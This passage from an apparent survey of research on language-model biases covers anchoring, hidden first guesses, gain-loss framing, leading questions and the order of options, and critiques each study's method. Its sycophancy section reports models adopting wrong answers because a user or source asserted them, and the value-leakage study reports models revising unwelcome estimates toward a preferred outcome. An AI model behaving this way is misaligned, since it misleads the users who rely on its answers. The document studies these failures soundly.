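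The thinking limits were a poor predictor of how many thinking tokens the models used. Claude stayed within them but used only 437, 575 and 620 tokens on average at the three positive limits. GPT-5.1 used between 116 and 118 tokens whatever the limit, because the service relaying the requests converted each limit into a general effort level. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the 1,024-token limit in 79 percent of calls, and Qwen3 did so in 52 percent. Kraishan therefore based the analysis on the tokens each model used. None of the averages exceeded about 3,400 tokens, so the study cannot show the effect of much longer reasoning.

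Kraishan also added an instruction to the anchoring prompts, telling the models to restate every number they contained before answering. This lowered the anchoring score on all five items, by 0.015 on average (p = .057). That is only about a tenth of the original bias, and DeepSeek-V3's score rose.

Five items are weak evidence that a result would hold for other scenarios, and adding more samples or models only makes the result for each of the five more precise. Even if all five items change in the same direction, a sign test, which counts only the direction of each change, gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = .0625, above the usual .05 threshold.

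With so few items, the study could also have missed a modest decline in anchoring from extra thinking. Kraishan contrasts the instruction, which had an effect on every item, with extra thinking, which did not reliably help. The instruction is easy enough to add that it is worth trying, but the data do not show that it works better than extra thinking.

### Guesses formed before the reasoning

The first answer can also come from the model itself, without appearing in the text. In *The First Impression Problem* (ICLR 2026), Dang, Li and colleagues measured these first guesses by making reasoning models skip their reasoning. They filled the thinking section with a sentence such as "I will answer directly", closed it, and had the model complete a phrase such as "The answer is:". They collected 64 answers per question, 16 from each of four versions of the prompt, because a model may lean towards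 several answers at once.

They then compared these guesses with the model's answer after full reasoning. For numerical questions, they averaged the distance between each guess and the reasoned answer. If the reasoned answer is 3, and 48 of 64 guesses are 2 and the other 16 are 3, the average distance is 48/64 = 0.75. For multiple-choice questions, they used the share of guesses that differ from the reasoned answer.

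The guesses were often wrong. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1 was right 76.7 percent of the time after reasoning, while its most common guess was right only 3.3 percent of the time. The models usually overcame a wrong guess by reasoning, but they reasoned for longer when the guess conflicted with the answer they reached. Dang and colleagues split each set of questions in half by the distance between the guess and the reasoned answer. Across three models and five sets of questions, reasoning was 15 to 43 percent longer in the half with the larger distance.

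For example, when asked how many times the letter R appears in "strawberry", DeepSeek-R1 guessed two. In its reasoning, it correctly counted three, but then wrote that it had always thought there were two and went through the spelling several more times before settling on three.

Harder questions might produce both worse guesses and longer reasoning, so Dang and colleagues measured how much a model wrote before it first reached an answer. That amount was mostly similar whether or not the guess conflicted with the result. The difference in total length came mainly from the rechecking afterwards.

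They also ran two interventions on a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In one, they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model's reasoning reached an answer. This removed 31 to 53 percent of the text that would have followed. Accuracy fell by less than a point on letter counting and rose on harder problems, partly because the model got stuck in repetitive loops less often. However, deleting the question also stops the model from checking its answer against it, so the guess may not be the only reason the text was shorter.

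The other intervention changed the guess itself and is better evidence that conflict lengthens reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 50 paraphrases of a statement such as "There are 3 letters 'r' in the word 'strawberry'" for each test question. They trained the comparison models on statements about other words.

| Statements in training | Average length, comparison → intervention | Accuracy, comparison → intervention |
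|---|---|---|
| Wrong, where the guess had been close to the reasoned answer | 356 → 455 tokens | 89.5 → 83.4% |
| Correct, where the guess had been far from it | 601 → 412 tokens | 67.0 → 76.6% |

Wrong statements made the reasoning longer and correct ones made it shorter. Accuracy also dropped after wrong statements, which suggests that a bad first guess sometimes affects the final answer. This experiment covered only letter counting in one model.

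The guess seems to return when the model attends to the question again. Just before the model wrote words such as "wait", its attention to the question rose to more than four times the usual level. A small classifier could predict the most common guess from the model's internal state with 85 percent accuracy while the model read the question, and with 72 percent accuracy at later points of rechecking. Existing methods for shortening reasoning cut the total length but did not remove the guess's influence. With these methods, responses were still 27 to 46 percent longer when the guess was far from the reasoned answer, compared with 32 percent without them.

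Such classifiers, known as probes, can also help predict a model's eventual choice before it starts to reason. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), probes predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answers to MMLU questions better than chance before any reasoning. On the harder GPQA questions, the answer became predictable much more gradually. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could often predict in advance whether a model would call an external tool. When they altered the internal signal for this decision, the model's behavior changed in 7 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model and the test. The model's reasoning often justified the new choice.

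Predicting a model's answer with a probe does not by itself show that the model has made a decision. In one task in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe could only guess at the final answer 16 tokens before the model first stated it in its conclusion, but was right 86 percent of the time one token before, because it was detecting a word the model was about to write. Changing the signal and observing the answer, as Esakkiraja and colleagues did, is therefore more informative than prediction alone.

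### Why longer reasoning can go with less bias

If a first guess affects how long a model reasons, researchers can't treat length as an independent cause of the answer. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found a clear case. They asked models for estimates such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet: an estimate on one side of a threshold would lead to a donation to a good cause, and one on the other side to a bad cause. The threshold was the model's median estimate without the bet, so an unaffected model should land on the good side half the time. The measure of bias was

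bias = 2 × (share of estimates on the good side − 0.5)

In most models, longer reasoning went with less bias. For Claude Opus 4.7, this held within eight of the nine questions, so the pattern did not arise only because some questions need more reasoning and also produce less bias. The correlation alone does not show that longer reasoning reduces bias.

However, most models reasoned longer and made more estimates when their first estimate fell on the bad side. Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, ended on the good side in 92 percent of the runs that started there and in 48 percent of those that started on the bad side. The formula gives a bias of 0.84 for the first group and −0.04 for the second. Because the second group tends to have longer reasoning, longer reasoning would be correlated with lower bias even if it did not make the model more objective.

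The model was more likely to revise an unwelcome estimate than a welcome one. Nearly half of the runs that started on the bad side moved to the good side, while just 8 percent of the other runs moved in the opposite direction. The runs that started on the bad side were therefore biased, although they look unbiased.

Betley and colleagues suggest that the final answer depends on the first estimate because the model anchors on it. The two may instead rest on the same assumptions, such as the size of the giraffe population, and would agree even without anchoring. Planting different first estimates at random would help distinguish the two explanations.

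More thinking may still reduce this bias. Bias fell when the researchers raised the effort setting, both in this task and in one where models chose at random between leisure activities. The model's first estimate cannot explain that result, because the researchers chose the setting. Kraishan's results for Claude also come from limits set in advance, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 largely determined their own reasoning length. Whether the researchers or the model determined reasoning length also matters for interpreting any link between that length and option order.

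## The wording of the question

The wording of a question can change the answer even when the prompt contains no hint, earlier answer or stray number. In the standard demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman (1981, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*) asked university students to imagine preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a program that would save 200 people and a program with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the certain option. Another group of 155 chose between the same options described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the certain option.

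Both groups faced the same outcomes, because saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life saved or lost affects them less than the one before. Saving 600 people does not feel three times as good as saving 200, so a one-third chance of saving 600 seems worth less than saving 200 for certain. Likewise, 600 deaths do not feel one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths seems better than 400 certain deaths.

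Research on language models uses "framing" both for this kind of redescription and for questions that suggest an answer, such as "This is a consumer question, right?" The two need different tests. When two descriptions are equivalent, there may be no correct choice, and the model's error is to change its choice when the description changes. A suggestive question usually has a correct answer, so researchers can measure whether the wording leads the model away from it.

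### Gains and losses

Models that answer immediately show the human pattern strongly. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) used four scenarios about a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. In each, the safe option keeps a third of what is at risk, and the gamble keeps everything or nothing. The researchers presented each scenario in both gain and loss wording, then subtracted the share of safe choices under loss wording from the share under gain wording. The gap ranged from 27 to 79 percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, chose the safe option 84 percent of the time under gain wording and 5 percent under loss wording.

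The researchers then let the models read more before answering. Each model saw the names of seven information cards, such as "Cost" and "Worst case", and chose up to two, three or four of them to read. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
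| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Two cards reduced the gap in every model, but with four cards GPT-4o-mini's gap was larger than with none. The reductions may not mean that the models became less sensitive to wording. Most of the cards' details count against the gamble in either frame, so they give a model that gambles under loss wording reasons to switch to the safe option. The cards also describe the outcomes in both wordings, and the conditions with cards used a two-step prompt instead of a single question. Chandramouli and Gernand note that cards balanced between the options would help separate these explanations.

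They also gave the original four scenarios to 198 students. The gap was 19 points when students opened at most one card before deciding, and there was no clear gap when they opened more. However, the students chose how many cards to open and always saw the gain scenarios first, so the cards may not explain the difference.

A result from one wording can also be a poor guide to another wording with the same frame. Without cards, rephrasing the scenarios changed the gap by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

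### Are reasoning models immune?

Chandramouli and Gernand did not test reasoning models, but they cite evidence that such models are largely insensitive to gain-loss wording. The evidence comes from *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which gave 20 models choices between monetary gambles. The frame barely affected reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it strongly affected conversational models.

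But the loss version in this experiment does not redescribe the gain version. In one pair, the model chooses between an 80 percent chance of $5,000 and a certain $3,500. The loss version puts "Lose" in front of both options, which turns winning money into losing it. A consistent model should therefore reverse its choice, and Ge and colleagues score it accordingly:

frame consistency = 1 − average of |P(option A | gains) − (1 − P(option A | losses))|

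A model that maximizes its expected payoff takes the gamble for gains, because 0.8 × 5,000 = 4,000 is more than 3,500. For losses, it accepts the certain 3,500. Its choice reverses, so it scores 1. Someone who takes the certain gain and gambles on the loss, as most people do in Tversky and Kahneman's problems, also reverses and scores 1. On this pair, the measure therefore cannot distinguish the classic human pattern from maximizing expected payoff. This may be one reason why the 360 people in the study appeared less sensitive to framing than the conversational models.

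The gambles also have an answer that a model can calculate, since one option in each pair has the higher expected payoff. In the disease problem, both programs save 200 people on average, so the same calculation favors neither and the wording can decide the choice. The result of Ge and colleagues is good evidence that reasoning models calculate expected payoffs reliably, but much weaker evidence about how they respond to two descriptions of the same outcome.

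A test with equivalent descriptions had a different result. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice on 240 high-stakes decisions, such as whether to adopt a treatment or make an investment. The prompt gave either the chance of success, such as 60 percent, or the matching chance of failure, 40 percent. The models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and the answer changed with the wording in 32.4 percent of cases.

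Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models that Ge and colleagues found insensitive, changed its answer in 32.6 percent of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 33.4 percent. GPT-4.1-mini, which has no reasoning phase, changed its answer slightly less often, in 29.2 percent. Chance explains little of this, because in a follow-up with three models, repeated answers to the same wording differed 7.1 percent of the time, while answers to opposite wordings differed 34.3 percent of the time. When the prompt stated both probabilities, the rate fell to 6.7 percent, which suggests that the models had been reacting to whichever one the prompt gave.

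The size of a framing effect also depends on which answers a model can give. Only 0.63 percent of the cases in the main experiment changed from "yes" to "no" or the reverse. All the other changes were into or out of "uncertain". The most common was from "uncertain" when the prompt gave the chance of success to "no" when it gave the chance of failure. Counting only reversals would have made the models look almost unaffected by framing. When the only options are A and B, a model cannot answer "uncertain", so a small shift near the point of indifference can appear as a complete reversal.

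A change in wording can shift a model's probabilities without changing its choices. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a case study of a decision model called Jev, asked it to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected value. In one version of the task, all 1,000 responses favored the certain outcome, whatever the frame. Yet loss wording lowered the probability that the model assigned to the gamble by 10.7 points on average. Kraishan's experiment, described earlier, used numbered scales, which can also detect shifts too small to change a choice. On those scales, the framing effects were the opposite of those seen in humans.

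### When a different wording carries different information

The largest comparison across models found an even bigger effect, but it is doubtful whether its two wordings are equivalent. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models from 11 families to imagine a vote between options A and B. In the individual wording, anyone who chooses A will survive, and anyone who chooses B will die if less than half of the people choose B. In the collective wording, those who choose B will die if more than half choose A, and "everyone will survive" if more than half choose B.

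The models chose B in 4.3 percent of trials under the individual wording and 68.8 percent under the collective wording. The three Mistral models went from 0 to 100 percent. The three DeepSeek models went from 25 to 35 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The wording effect was smaller in responses that included a reasoning trace. The share choosing B rose from 0.3 to 25.4 percent between the wordings in those responses, and from 5.4 to 81.1 percent in the others. Wang and Zhang did not assign reasoning at random, so other differences between the models may explain part of this gap.

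Wang and Zhang call the two wordings logically equivalent because any given combination of the voter's choice and the majority's leads to the same fate for the voter under both. Their table is correct except for an exact tie, for which the collective wording does not specify an outcome. But a voter does not know what the majority will choose, and if everyone reads the same text, the wording is evidence about the majority's choice.

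Changing the answer when the wording changes is not an error in itself. A voter who wants as many people as possible to survive, and who expects the others to answer as these models did, can consistently choose A under the individual wording and B under the collective wording, because only the expected majority has changed. Under the individual wording, about 4 percent choose B, so joining them means dying without saving anyone. Under the collective wording, about 69 percent choose B, so everyone survives and the voter can support the cooperative option at no risk.

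This defense does not show that the models reasoned that way. They had to reply with a single letter, and many may have just responded to "you will survive" in one prompt and "everyone will survive" in the other. An experiment could settle this by stating how the others will vote. If both prompts said that 30 percent will choose B, choosing B would be fatal under either wording. The wording would then carry no information about the majority, so a model that wanted to survive but still switched to B would be making a mistake.

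Even the two wordings of the disease problem may not be perfectly equivalent. "200 people are saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated, and a reader could take it to mean at least 200. "400 people will die" is harder to read optimistically. Chandramouli and Gernand raise this possibility because the outbreak scenario accounted for most of the gap that remained in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o once they could read cards. In those runs, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option 73 percent of the time when the outbreak was worded as deaths, and at least 96.7 percent of the time in every other scenario.

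### Questions that name an answer

Suggestive questions can change factual answers too. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) presents FramingQA, a benchmark built from 756 cases in law, medicine, finance and robotics. In one legal case, a user wants to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local store has closed. Specialists determined that the correct category is "courts". A question can name that category ("Is this a courts question?") or a wrong one ("Is this a consumer question?"). The yes/no questions also come in negated form ("This is not a courts question, correct?"), so a model cannot do well by always agreeing.

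A question can suggest an answer by naming an option, or through a premise that draws attention to facts favoring one, such as the user's dissatisfaction with the closed store. Some questions do both.

Kim and colleagues tested nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy on neutrally worded multiple-choice questions was between 55 and 62 percent. It rose to between 70 and 90 percent when the wording favored the correct option, and fell below the neutral level in seven of the nine models when the wording favored a wrong one.

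The average does not show the large difference between naming a wrong option in the question and favoring one in a premise. When the question named a wrong option and gave no premise, accuracy ranged from 28 to 61 percent. When a premise favored a wrong option but the question remained neutral, accuracy was between 67 and 85 percent, which is higher than with no premise. So the harm came from naming the option in the question. Adding a premise to such a question made little further difference.

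No model on the benchmark answered every yes/no version of even one case correctly. This result is less informative than it looks, because each case has about 63 such versions. A model that was right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, would pass only about 4 percent of cases. The tested models averaged 52 to 61 percent on these questions, while always answering "yes" would score about 50 percent. On multiple-choice questions, models made no errors on 1.4 to 35.2 percent of cases. Within each model family, larger models were less affected by wording that named a wrong option.

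In the robotics cases, GPT-4.1 mini planned household tasks for a simulated robot. It completed an average of 55 percent of each task when the instruction was biased in the right direction and 52 percent when it was biased in the wrong direction.

### False premise or social pressure?

Kim and colleagues argue that in these errors the model reasons from a false assumption in the question, rather than giving in to social pressure as in sycophancy. Their results only partly support this. The models could write at most 16 tokens, so they produced no reasoning to inspect. The misleading premises also did less damage than one would expect if the models were reasoning from them.

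"Is this a consumer question?" also assumes very little, since someone with no opinion could ask it, whereas "This is a consumer question, right?" reveals what the user believes. FramingQA contains both forms, and comparing them would be a useful first check. If the second form had a much larger effect, the user's apparent belief would matter, not just the mention of an option.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, take the opposite view: a model that changes its answer because a user sounds certain, without any new content, is responding to social pressure. They added remarks for or against an answer to moral dilemmas, debate questions and comparisons of two texts, and computed

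S = log₁₀ [P(answer | remark in favor) / P(answer | remark against)]

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means that the direction of the remark made no difference, and a score of 1 means that the model gave the answer ten times as often after a remark in its favor. Scores were mostly positive across six models and generally rose with the certainty expressed. Remarks phrased as commands had the most consistent effect, while questions were often the weakest. When Llama 4 Scout compared two texts, highly certain commands produced a score of 1.83 and highly certain questions only 0.02.

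A more certain remark could influence a model more either because people who are certain are harder to contradict or because they are more likely to be right, which makes the remark stronger evidence. Showing that the model knew the remark was false does not settle which explanation is correct. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that models could identify 51 to 75 percent of the false assumptions they had failed to challenge when asked about them directly. The paper attributes the failures to sycophancy because the models had the knowledge, but the models may also have answered the question without checking its assumptions.

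A better experiment keeps the false claim the same and changes who makes it and who will see the answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* did this with two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5, and Claude Sonnet 5. The models also adopted wrong answers attributed to sources other than the user, and they adopted them far more often from apparently credible sources than from the user. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer more often chose the source's. It made little difference whether the user would see the reply or only a private grader would.

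An attempt to please the user in the moment is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. Still, the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. Training that rewards agreement could also leave models with a habit of deferring to users that persists when no user is watching.

These experiments used stated claims, so they do not directly test assumptions built into a question, but the same design would work for FramingQA. Researchers could present a leading question either as the user's own or as an item on a printed form, and tell the model that either the user or only a grader will see the answer. The effect should shrink when the user is absent if social pressure causes it, but stay the same if the model is reasoning from a false assumption. Researchers could also tell the model that the option named in the question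 was chosen at random. The wording would then give no evidence about the answer or what anyone believes, so any remaining effect would come from mentioning the option alone.

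## The order of options and information

Rearranging a prompt can change a model's answer even if every sentence stays the same. Researchers study three kinds of order bias, which involve the order of the answer options in a multiple-choice question, of two candidates that a model compares, or of the premises or documents it must reason from. Repeating the question with these parts reordered can expose all three, but some ways of reordering miss biases that others detect.

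### How reordering exposes a bias

For answer options, the most direct method moves the correct answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the correct answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, C and D, and measured accuracy each time. Their measure of bias is the gap

Δ = highest accuracy at any position − lowest accuracy at any position

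If a model scores 80 percent when the correct answer is at A, 72 percent when it is at B, and something in between at C and D, the gap between its best and worst positions is 8 points. Moving an option also changes its letter, so the gap can partly reflect a preference for certain letters, which has to be tested separately.

Shuffling the options at random is a weaker test. If correct answers are spread evenly across the positions before and after the shuffle, a model that always picks A gets the same score both times. To detect this bias, researchers also have to count how often the model chooses each letter.

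With two candidates, researchers swap them. A model that judges only their content picks the same candidate both times, while one that goes by position picks the same slot. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked models to choose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its risk. They separated position from preference by comparing the log-odds of choosing A over B in the two orders:

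position effect = (log-odds in original order + log-odds after swap) / 2

preference = (log-odds in original order − log-odds after swap) / 2

Suppose the log-odds of choosing A are 3 in the original order and 1 after the swap. The position effect is then 2 and the preference is 1. The model chooses A both times, so it picks a different portfolio after the swap, even though it mildly prefers the one originally listed first.

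Averaging over both orders is a common remedy, but it can make a strong bias look like indifference. A model that always picks A will choose each candidate exactly half the time across the two orders. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) calls this behavior "position lock" and reports a score of 1.000 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a set of forced choices between A and B.

Liu and colleagues gave models a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document to five different positions. Most models did better when it was near the beginning or the end than in the middle, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". In multiple-choice questions, by contrast, models generally did best when the correct answer came first.

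Earlier work found a document effect of over 20 points for GPT-3.5. In the eight newer models that Li and colleagues tested, the gap in English ranged from 2.1 to 6.8 points. Chance may account for much of the smaller gaps, because each position had only 500 questions and random variation alone would produce some gap between the highest and lowest scores.

Order sometimes carries information. A search engine lists the most relevant results first, and a story usually tells events in the order they happened. A model that uses this information is not biased, so tests for order bias need material whose order carries no information.

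### What the architecture favors

In a language model, attention at each token can use information from that token and earlier ones but not later ones, a restriction called causal masking. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) works out how this restriction affects each position's influence as information passes through many layers.

Causal masking favors the start of a text, and the effect grows with the number of layers. Suppose a text has three tokens, and each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and everything before it. After one layer, a third of the last token's information comes from each of the three. After two layers, 61 percent comes from the first token, 28 percent from the second and 11 percent from the third. The first token's share grows because the other two already contained information from it after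 the first layer.

Residual connections work in the opposite direction. Each layer adds its output to a token's existing state instead of replacing it, so a token keeps some of its own information. Herasimchyk and colleagues describe a layer as

R = (1 − λ)I + λA

where A contains the attention shares, I leaves every token as it was, and λ is the weight of attention. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives the influence of each token on the last position, where the model predicts the next token. With λ = 1/2 in both layers of the example, the shares become 32, 24 and 44 percent. The middle token now has the least influence. Positional encodings, which supply information about where tokens are, often add a further advantage for recent text.

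Herasimchyk and colleagues compared this theory with the measured influence of tokens in ten models, using 30 combinations of models and text collections. On a scale where 1 is the full length of the text, the average distance between the predicted and measured profiles was 0.09. For a theory that leaves out residual connections, it was 0.62.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found the same U shape in networks with random weights, so it doesn't depend on anything learned from text. The U shape remained in a small Qwen2 model after ordinary training. Chowdhury thinks it can be overcome, since training can teach a model to attend to the middle of its input.

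However, the theory describes how strongly each token influences the next one on average, not how often a model answers correctly, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to performance for future work. Weak influence may also be only part of the problem. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Cui and Sang (2026) placed reasoning tasks at different points in long filler text and found that models often answered from the wrong text. In the first five models they tested, 76 percent of the errors on tasks in the middle matched the surrounding filler, compared with 22 percent for tasks at the end. In all nine models they eventually tested, repeating the task at the end of prompts of about 8,000 tokens brought accuracy within 4 points of its level for tasks placed at the end.

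The theory also cannot explain why similarly built models favor different positions. Six of the seven open models that Buchanan and Foster tested leaned towards the first portfolio, while Gemma 4 leaned towards the second. Wang and colleagues, whose work on judges came up earlier, found that reasoning models favored the last option. They suggest that these models treat later options as more considered because they learned from texts in which the conclusion follows the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 is not a reasoning model but had a similar preference, which they attribute to shared training data.

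Differences between languages also suggest that training contributes to order bias, since each model's architecture is the same in every language. With a chain of thought, moving the correct answer changed GPT-5.2's accuracy by 3.6 points in English and 20.8 points in Chinese. For Qwen3-32B, the change was 2.9 points in English, 3.7 in Japanese and 29.5 in Arabic. Causal masking and residual connections may make some positions easier to use, but what a model has learned seems to determine how much that matters and which option benefits.

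### Why the order of premises matters

Premises raise an additional difficulty because a model has to combine them. Take four statements in the order in which an argument would use them:

- The pump is on.
- If the pump is on, the tank fills.
- If the tank fills, the alarm sounds.
- If the alarm sounds, the gate closes.

The model has to determine whether the gate closes. The text before each rule contains the information needed to apply it, so by the fourth statement the model's internal state can include the fact that the alarm sounds.

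If the list is reversed, the rule about the gate comes first, and nothing before it indicates whether the alarm sounds. The fact about the pump comes last. Because of causal masking, the model cannot then update its representation of the earlier rules, so it has to assemble the whole chain after it has read the list.

Written reasoning can solve this problem by restating the premises so that each step follows the one it depends on: the pump is on, so the tank fills, so the alarm sounds, so the gate closes. But the model still has to find the right premise for each step. If it follows the reversed list from the top, it may begin with "The alarm sounds, so the gate closes" before it has established that the alarm sounds. Here the answer would be correct by luck, but if the last statement said that the pump was off, the same reasoning would reach a conclusion that does not follow.

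Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, tested models that predate today's reasoning models. The models were most accurate when the premises appeared in the order of the proof, and rearranging the premises could lower accuracy by more than 30 percent. A person may also find rearranged premises harder to follow, but can reread them as often as necessary. A model can approximate rereading only by writing the premises out again or by attending back to them as it reasons.

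### Whether reasoning reduces order bias

Reasoning should reduce order bias if it makes a model consider each option on its merits. Li and colleagues found that reasoning usually did reduce the bias on MMLU. The table gives the gap between the best and worst positions, in percentage points. All eight models ran without a built-in reasoning phase and were prompted to produce a chain of thought.

| Model | Immediate answer | Chain of thought | Immediate, with five examples | Chain of thought, with five examples |
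|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 56.9 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 19.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 8.1 |

Adding "Let's think step by step" reduced the gap in six of the eight models, left it unchanged in GPT-5.2, and raised it slightly in DeepSeek-V3.2. With worked examples in the prompt, the chain of thought reduced the gap in every model except GPT-5.2, where the gap rose from 2.2 to 8.1 points. Examples can introduce their own bias, as they did in Qwen3-1.7B, where reasoning removed most of it.

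Li and colleagues go further and call models with a built-in reasoning phase nearly immune to position bias, based on tests of two DeepSeek models. Turning on the reasoning phase made DeepSeek-V3.2 more even across answer positions, while DeepSeek-V4 already had little bias. Both were also more even across document positions.

To find out why, Li and colleagues examined 65 document questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning. In 66 percent of them, the model without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting documents or had overlooked the most relevant one. Reasoning plausibly helps by letting the model compare documents before answering, and this benefit would not depend on each document's position.

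Buchanan and Foster found the opposite with portfolios. They tested four small models with and without an instruction to explain their reasoning before choosing. The table gives the position effect in log-odds, where a positive number favors the first option. Dividing this effect by the study's estimate of the weight a model gives to expected return shows roughly how much extra expected return would have the same effect as being listed first.

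| Model | Position effect, immediate → reasoning | Worth in percentage points of return |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 → 2.628 | 4.5 → 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 → 1.520 | 3.9 → 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 → 2.134 | 2.9 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.305 → −1.141 | 1.0 → −1.9 |

Before reasoning, Llama's position effect of 0.172 means odds of about 1.2 to 1 in favor of the first of two equally attractive portfolios. After reasoning, the effect is 2.628, or odds of about 14 to 1. Part of this increase may arise because the final answer letter mostly repeats a conclusion the model has already written, which tends to make the log-odds large whichever option it chooses. This would also raise the models' sensitivity to return, which did rise. But the position effect grew faster in all four models, so whether a portfolio came first or second mattered more, relative to its return, after reasoning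 than before.

The reversal in Qwen3 8B is less certain because, even without a chain of thought, the direction of the model's position bias depends on which portfolios it compares. Its position effect was positive on the menus in the table but averaged −0.99 on menus drawn at random from the same range.

The difference in tasks is a more likely reason for the two studies' disagreement than model size, because both tested Qwen3-8B. With a chain of thought, its gap on MMLU fell from 6.6 to 5.0 points, while its position effect on portfolios grew. An MMLU question has a correct answer that reasoning can help a model find, whereas the choice between a safe portfolio and a more profitable one depends on how much risk is acceptable. A model can write a sensible case for either portfolio, and the order in which they appear may influence which case it writes.

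### Longer reasoning and harder questions

*More Thinking, More Bias* (Wang, 2026) challenged the idea that reasoning protects against order bias. Position bias rose with the length of the reasoning in 12 of 13 configurations of reasoning models. The overall effect was small in a model with 671 billion parameters.

This finding is compatible with that of Li and colleagues, because they compare answers with and without reasoning, while Wang compares longer and shorter reasoning. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a position bias of 10 points when it answers immediately. When it reasons, the bias is 2 points on questions where its reasoning is short and 6 points on questions where it is long. Reasoning then reduces the bias on both kinds of question, even though the bias is larger when the reasoning is longer.

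Question difficulty could produce this pattern. A model tends to write more about a hard question, and it may also be more likely to fall back on position when the content doesn't settle the answer. Buchanan and Foster provide good evidence that models rely more on position when the choice is hard. They showed seven models pairs of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position each time. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14 percent of comparisons where a higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42 percent where the two portfolios were about equally attractive to the model.

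This can happen even if the position effect stays the same size. In the log-odds example above, a position effect of 2 outweighed a preference of 1, but it would not have changed the choice if the preference had been 5. A model can therefore have a constant tendency towards one slot that changes its answer only when the options are close. The models in this experiment answered immediately, so these results do not show that reasoning length had a separate effect.

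Wang also resumed the models' reasoning from different points, an intervention that provides stronger evidence than the correlation. Shifts towards favored positions rose from 16 percent for early points to 32 percent for later ones. Question difficulty alone cannot explain this increase if the early and late points come from the same questions. It still might if they come from different questions, since hard questions tend to produce long chains of thought and only long chains have late points.

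Even with the same questions, the intervention changes more than the length of the reasoning. Longer reasoning also contains more statements about particular options, and the model builds on them when it resumes. The bias may therefore accumulate in the text the model has written, much as a hint's influence can spread over many sentences. To test whether length itself matters, researchers could replace the later text with equally long text that favors no option.

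Difficulty probably explains part of the relationship between length and bias, but Wang's intervention suggests that it doesn't explain all of it. The effect could be small in the 671-billion-parameter model either because fewer questions are hard for a more capable model or because such a model is better at keeping track of the options during a long chain of thought.

Comparing many answers to the same question would help, because it would hold difficulty constant. Setting the amount of reasoning in advance would also help. The relationship between reasoning length and bias also varies by type of bias. In the work on bets and donations described earlier, Betley and colleagues found that longer reasoning was associated with less bias in most models, but not in the Qwen models.

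### Order effects in strong models

Strong reasoning models are barely sensitive to the order of the options on questions they can answer. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with the five options in their original order and then shuffled. Of these questions, 77 came from a test published after the models' training data ended and 1,037 came from older tests. Shuffling did not significantly change any model's accuracy on either set.

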